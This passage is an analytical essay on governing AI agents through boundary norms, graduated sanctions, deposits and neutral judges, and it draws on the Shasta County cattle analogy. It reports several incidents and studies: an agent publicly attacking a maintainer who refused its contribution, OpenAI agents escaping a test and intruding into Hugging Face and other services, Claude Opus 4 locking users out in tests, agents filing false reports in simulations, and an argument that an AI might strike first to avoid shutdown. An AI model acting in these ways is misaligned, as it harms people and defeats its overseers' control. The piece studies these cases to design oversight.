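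Critch also thinks boundaries could fill a gap in bargaining theory. What two people agree on depends on what each would have if the talks failed, and the theory has no rule for what counts as failure. Suppose two neighbours can gain $100 by cooperating, and that without a deal the first would have $40 and the second nothing. If they split the remaining $60 equally, they end up with $70 and $30. If the first can threaten to do $20 of damage to the second if talks fail, there is $80 to split, and they end up with $80 and $20, so the threat earns the first neighbour $10. If both accept that failure means each keeps to his own side of the boundary, the threat earns him nothing.

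The main difficulty is that an agent can do a lot of harm without breaking into anything. Rathbun published its attack on its own blog, using public tools, and never broke into Shambaugh's accounts. A defender of Critch's approach can reply that a boundary may also limit what people do through open channels, as the norms of Shasta County limited what a man could decently say when he collected his stray cattle. But then the two sides have to agree on where the boundary is, because they can't simply observe it. The approach therefore works best for servers, accounts and bodies, and gives much less guidance about reputation.

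### An agent traceable to its operator

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had got out of an internal test intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. News reports attributed it to an "external AI agent", and speculation about whose agent it was lasted for days, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

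The victim knew about the crossing before it knew who the operator was, and the operator didn't know about the crossing for six days after the agents had finished. It was like an unbranded steer turning up on a neighbour's land when its owner hadn't counted his herd. OpenAI later said its agents had also used accounts on four other services.

Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator of the agent, Rathbun, came forward only after six days, and anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied having ordered or read the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the post at 20 per cent, and that a person wrote it while posing as an AI at 5 per cent. The agent's proposal, attack and later apology all fell within an unbroken stretch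 of 59 hours, which suggests that a program was acting. But the operator had a reason to play down their part, and nobody else has seen the operator's logs. The odds are Shambaugh's own judgement as the victim, though he also sets out the evidence against it.

People can impose sanctions before that question is answered. Shasta's residents held owners responsible for their cattle no matter how the animals got out, but they had to know whose cattle they were. A platform could make an agent's operator identifiable without publishing anyone's name if it gave each agent a permanent label, kept the operator's identity on file, and released it when a victim showed that the agent had done harm.

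### Someone with something to lose

The condition *p* × *S* > *g* requires that somebody bears the loss and takes it into account. If a platform bans an agent, the operator loses whatever it costs him to set up another. Suppose this is $5 of his time and a crossing is worth $10 to him. The ban won't deter him even if the platform catches him every time.

A refundable deposit would make the loss larger. If the platform catches half of all crossings, it needs a deposit of more than $15, because the operator then loses over $20 half the time to gain $10. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge AI agents the equivalent of $100 per contribution. Such a fee would deter careful operators as well as careless ones, whereas a deposit costs a careful operator almost nothing.

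These losses all fall on the operator, and it is much less clear what an agent itself can lose. Banning or deleting an agent may prevent further crossings, but it deters the agent only if the prospect affects how it behaves.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want advanced AI systems to have something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they imagine a capable system whose goals differ from people's. People can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to switch it off sooner. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. People can't solve this by promising to treat the system kindly, because it has no reason to believe them.

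Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Small exchanges then become safe for both sides, and each side expects future benefits that it would lose in a conflict. Suppose an attack would gain a system 100 once, while trade brings it 10 a year. The system does better by keeping the peace if it expects more than ten years of trade.

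The strongest objection is that the benefits of trade may shrink as these systems improve. If people can offer only 2 a year, the system needs to expect more than fifty years of trade for trade to be worth more than an attack, and a more capable system would probably also gain more from attacking. One reply is that trade benefits even unequal partners. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. But the system's gain from trade could still be smaller than what it could take by force.

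*Against Coercion* (2026) offers another reply, that AI systems would also need the law to protect them from each other, so none would want to destroy it. This works only as long as no system is far ahead of the rest and the systems don't combine against people.

The objection is much weaker for today's agents, which can't overpower anybody. If an agent had its own account holding money it earned, people could sanction it by taking small amounts. A victim could also sue the agent when its operator is anonymous.

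### A memory of past crossings

Rathbun's operator published the "soul document" that set out the agent's character. The document said that the agent would "wake up fresh" each session, that its files were its memory, and that it could change them. A warning to such an agent lasts beyond the session only if it is saved in those files, where the agent or its operator can delete it. The operator also said he had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

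The record therefore has to be somewhere the offender can't edit it. Shambaugh asked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, not to delete the agent's account, so that the public could still see what had happened. The AI Incident Database's public entry on the case, which includes *Report 6870* (2026), describes the agent as having "allegedly" published the attack. But such a record identifies the agent by a name that its operator could quickly change.

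In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) models a penalty that depends on a count of past offences, and the count can fade over time. A platform might charge $10 for the first offence, $20 for the second and $30 for the third, and take one off the count after each month without an offence. The model is theoretical, and Harré reports no experiment with it.

Whether an agent is ever sanctioned depends partly on how long its violations stay on record. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) specifies graduated sanctions for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge, based on each agent's violations in the last 50 rounds. In simulations of 500 rounds, no agent reached the first sanction, partly because a separate reputation system had already reduced the influence of agents that misbehaved, and partly because they didn't collect enough violations within 50 rounds. If a sanction required five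 violations in that period, an agent that broke a rule every fifteenth round would never receive one. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the sanctions are needed or would work.

Graduated sanctions would also require deciding whose record a boundary crossing goes on. If an operator runs a hundred copies of an agent with the same model and instructions, a crossing by one is strong evidence about the other ninety-nine, so a landowner judging how careless a neighbour is should count their crossings together. If the operator changes the model, the old record may be weak evidence of how the agent will behave, but it is still good evidence about the operator.

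### Sanctions of several sizes

People already have a range of responses to an AI agent.

| Step | What people can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the operator, or write to the agent | Somebody reads it and remembers it |
| Report | Tell a platform, a public database or the press | The report is accurate |
| Restriction | Slow the agent down, limit what it can open, or suspend it | A new identity costs something |
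| Claim | Keep a deposit or sue the operator | People can find the operator or his money |
| Shutdown | Stop the agent | The operator or the company that hosts it cooperates |

Reports about disputes between people and AI agents can be inaccurate, as reports about disputes between neighbours can. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article on Shambaugh's case because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up.

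Restriction is the easiest step to adjust. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a platform that first moves an offending agent to low-value dealings under closer watch, then removes it for a fixed period. The restrictions grow tighter or longer with repeated violations. A pause is milder for an agent than prison is for a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline for a while without doing it permanent harm. A pause therefore probably deters mainly through the work the operator loses.

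Speed is a more serious problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions in roughly two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. A victim who sent a complaint and allowed a day for an answer would have faced about 7,000 more actions. Cattle might stray a few times a season, which leaves time for a telephone call between crossings. With agents, the early steps have to include an automatic pause that lasts until a person has looked at what happened.

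OpenAI went straight to the last step by deactivating the model, encrypting it and cutting off researchers' access. That was reasonable, given the harm another boundary crossing could do, but it provides no evidence on whether milder steps deter agents.

### What AI systems may do in return

Developers allow AI systems very little self-help. A model can refuse a request and explain why. In August 2025 Anthropic also let two of its Claude models end a conversation in extreme cases of abuse, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed. The user could start a new conversation at once, so this was closer to avoidance than a penalty. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic lets the model object openly but asks it, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

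Tests that Anthropic described in May 2025 gave a reason for caution. When Claude Opus 4 discovered serious wrongdoing by its users and had instructions to act boldly, it often locked them out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Most Shasta ranchers would have tried several milder responses first.

Rathbun skipped the early steps too. Its first known response to a closed contribution was to publicly attack Shambaugh by name, though he hadn't wronged it. The agent's soul document included instructions not to "stand down" and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it, which may have led it to treat a routine refusal as a challenge. Shambaugh notes that the document was otherwise tame. This is a single case, and the operator's role remains uncertain, so it shows what an agent with public accounts can do to a person but not how often agents do it.

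Many people would say an AI system should have no sanction beyond refusal. A model may misjudge what it sees, and a user can lie to it to turn it against somebody. If thousands of copies share the same flaw, they may all punish innocent people in the same way. People punished unjustly by an agent may also be unable to find its owner, whereas they could confront a neighbour.

The strongest objection to limiting agents to refusal is that it doesn't deter an abusive user, who loses nothing by asking again. Nor can an agent that trades on somebody's behalf protect its owner if others know it will never respond to cheating. The best reply is that the agent can tell its operator, who can then complain, ban or sue. This keeps the decision with a person who is answerable for it. But reporting fails if the operator is the one doing wrong, and it is slow where agents deal with each other thousands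 of times a day. For agents that deal mainly with people, the case for stopping at refusal and a report to the operator seems much stronger, at least until the other requirements are in place.

### Experiments with agents that can punish

Researchers have already tested sanctions beyond refusal between AI agents. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the 2006 experiment in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a language model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to the group's fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take away three. The experimenters shuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could retaliate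 against a particular punisher.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% (final periods) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama cooperated as much as people did while hardly punishing anyone. Every model used more rewards than punishments, but people did the opposite. The o1 and o3 models, which generate long reasoning before answering, mostly contributed less, and some of their responses stated that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, most played only five games, and newer models may behave differently.

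*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested language models in a game almost identical to Fehr and Gächter's, in which four agents with 20 points each played ten rounds. The power to punish raised contributions sharply among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared with and without it, by as much as 53 per cent of an agent's points. Models that spent more on punishment saw larger falls, though the influence could run either way, since falling contributions give an agent more group members to punish.

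Punishment also had little room to raise contributions. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline, but eight of the eleven models with complete results were still giving at least 78 per cent of their points in the last round. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and trivial changes altered their behaviour. In another game, reversing the order of the two listed actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

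*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports much the same for models of several sizes. Adding punishment lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12. The agents also hardly ever retaliated from one round to the next. But Rathbun, an agent with a combative character and a public blog, did retaliate against a refusal, so an agent's behaviour in a bare game is poor evidence of how it will behave under different instructions.

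In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a simulated fishery could propose rules and vote on them, and the software enforced the result. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance of all five surviving by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the advantage disappeared.

These results give no reason to assume that a penalty that works on ranchers or students will work on an AI agent. They are better evidence about agents penalized by other agents than about operators, who are people and firms and can lose money.

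### A limit on retaliation

A quarrel fades only if each reply does less harm than the last (*r* × *m* < 1). An agent can write a thousand-word attack in minutes, so effort does little to hold it back, and the rules have to set the limit.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when agents can use sanctions as weapons. They simulated marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing fleets sharing a lake. They made half the agents in each simulation "bad", either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code, or by instructing them to win at all costs. For 15 rounds, any agent could report another for breaking the rules.

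In the simplest version, one report permanently removed the target. Bad agents in the first two settings filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the agents trained on harmful material mostly reported accurately, probably because they gained from removing anyone who took too many fish.

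Ye and Steinhardt then made an agent's influence depend on its record as a reporter. If *v* is the number of its accurate reports, its rating is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

In one version, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. In another, each false report adds more than the last. With a factor of 3, the first adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9. The checker examines an accused agent only when its reporters' ratings total at least two thirds, which is a newcomer's rating.

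| False reports so far | Rating, equal penalties | Rating, escalating penalties | Reports needed to trigger a check (escalating) | Accurate reports needed to regain a newcomer's rating (escalating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 7 | 36 |

This is graduated sanctioning, but only of those who misuse sanctions. An agent that breaks the original rules still faces only one penalty, removal.

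The researchers compared this with a strict rule that removed anyone whose report failed the check. They scored each rule by how well it removed bad agents and spared good ones, with 1 meaning no better than chance. The strict rule did best in five of the six settings where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the reports. The graduated rule did better in all six other settings. In the chatbot setting with agents trained on harmful material, it scored 2.39 and the strict rule 0.72, because the strict rule also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes. A light first response suits offences that may be accidents, as it does with stray cattle.

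The simulation leaves out a lot. Its agents were either good or bad, and its checker was a small language model that a clever adversary might learn to deceive. Reducing a punisher's influence after each unfounded sanction could apply to people too, since a competitor can file false complaints about someone else's agent.

### A neutral judge

The same experiments give some direct evidence that a judge helps. When a checker examined each report before removing anyone, the score rose in 11 of the 12 settings and stayed the same in the other.

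No such judge handled the incidents of 2026. OpenAI reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion with outside advisers, under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. METR could describe what the agents had done but had no power to decide what OpenAI owed anyone.

An operator may also be the only one who knows that its agent has crossed a boundary. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The delay was between ten and forty days, whereas Hugging Face had heard within about a day. A rancher who finds his cow in a neighbour's field and rings at once is treating the neighbour well. A rule with a deadline, and somebody to enforce it, would make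 prompt notice depend less on the operator's goodwill.

If AI systems come to have legal claims of their own, the judge will have to hear both sides. *Against Coercion* would give a system ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and of the computers it needs, with rights as firm as a person's right to his own body. People would then lose their final sanction, switching the system off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights needn't go so far. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's and require a fair procedure before the state takes something away. According to the article, these rules would not prevent people from switching off a system that has rights.

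A platform could pause an agent at the first sign of serious harm, then let its operator or the agent itself contest the decision. If the platform is wrong, the operator has lost some hours of work. An agent that punishes a person before hearing their side can do damage that is much harder to reverse. Rathbun apologised to Shambaugh, but its attack on him stayed online.
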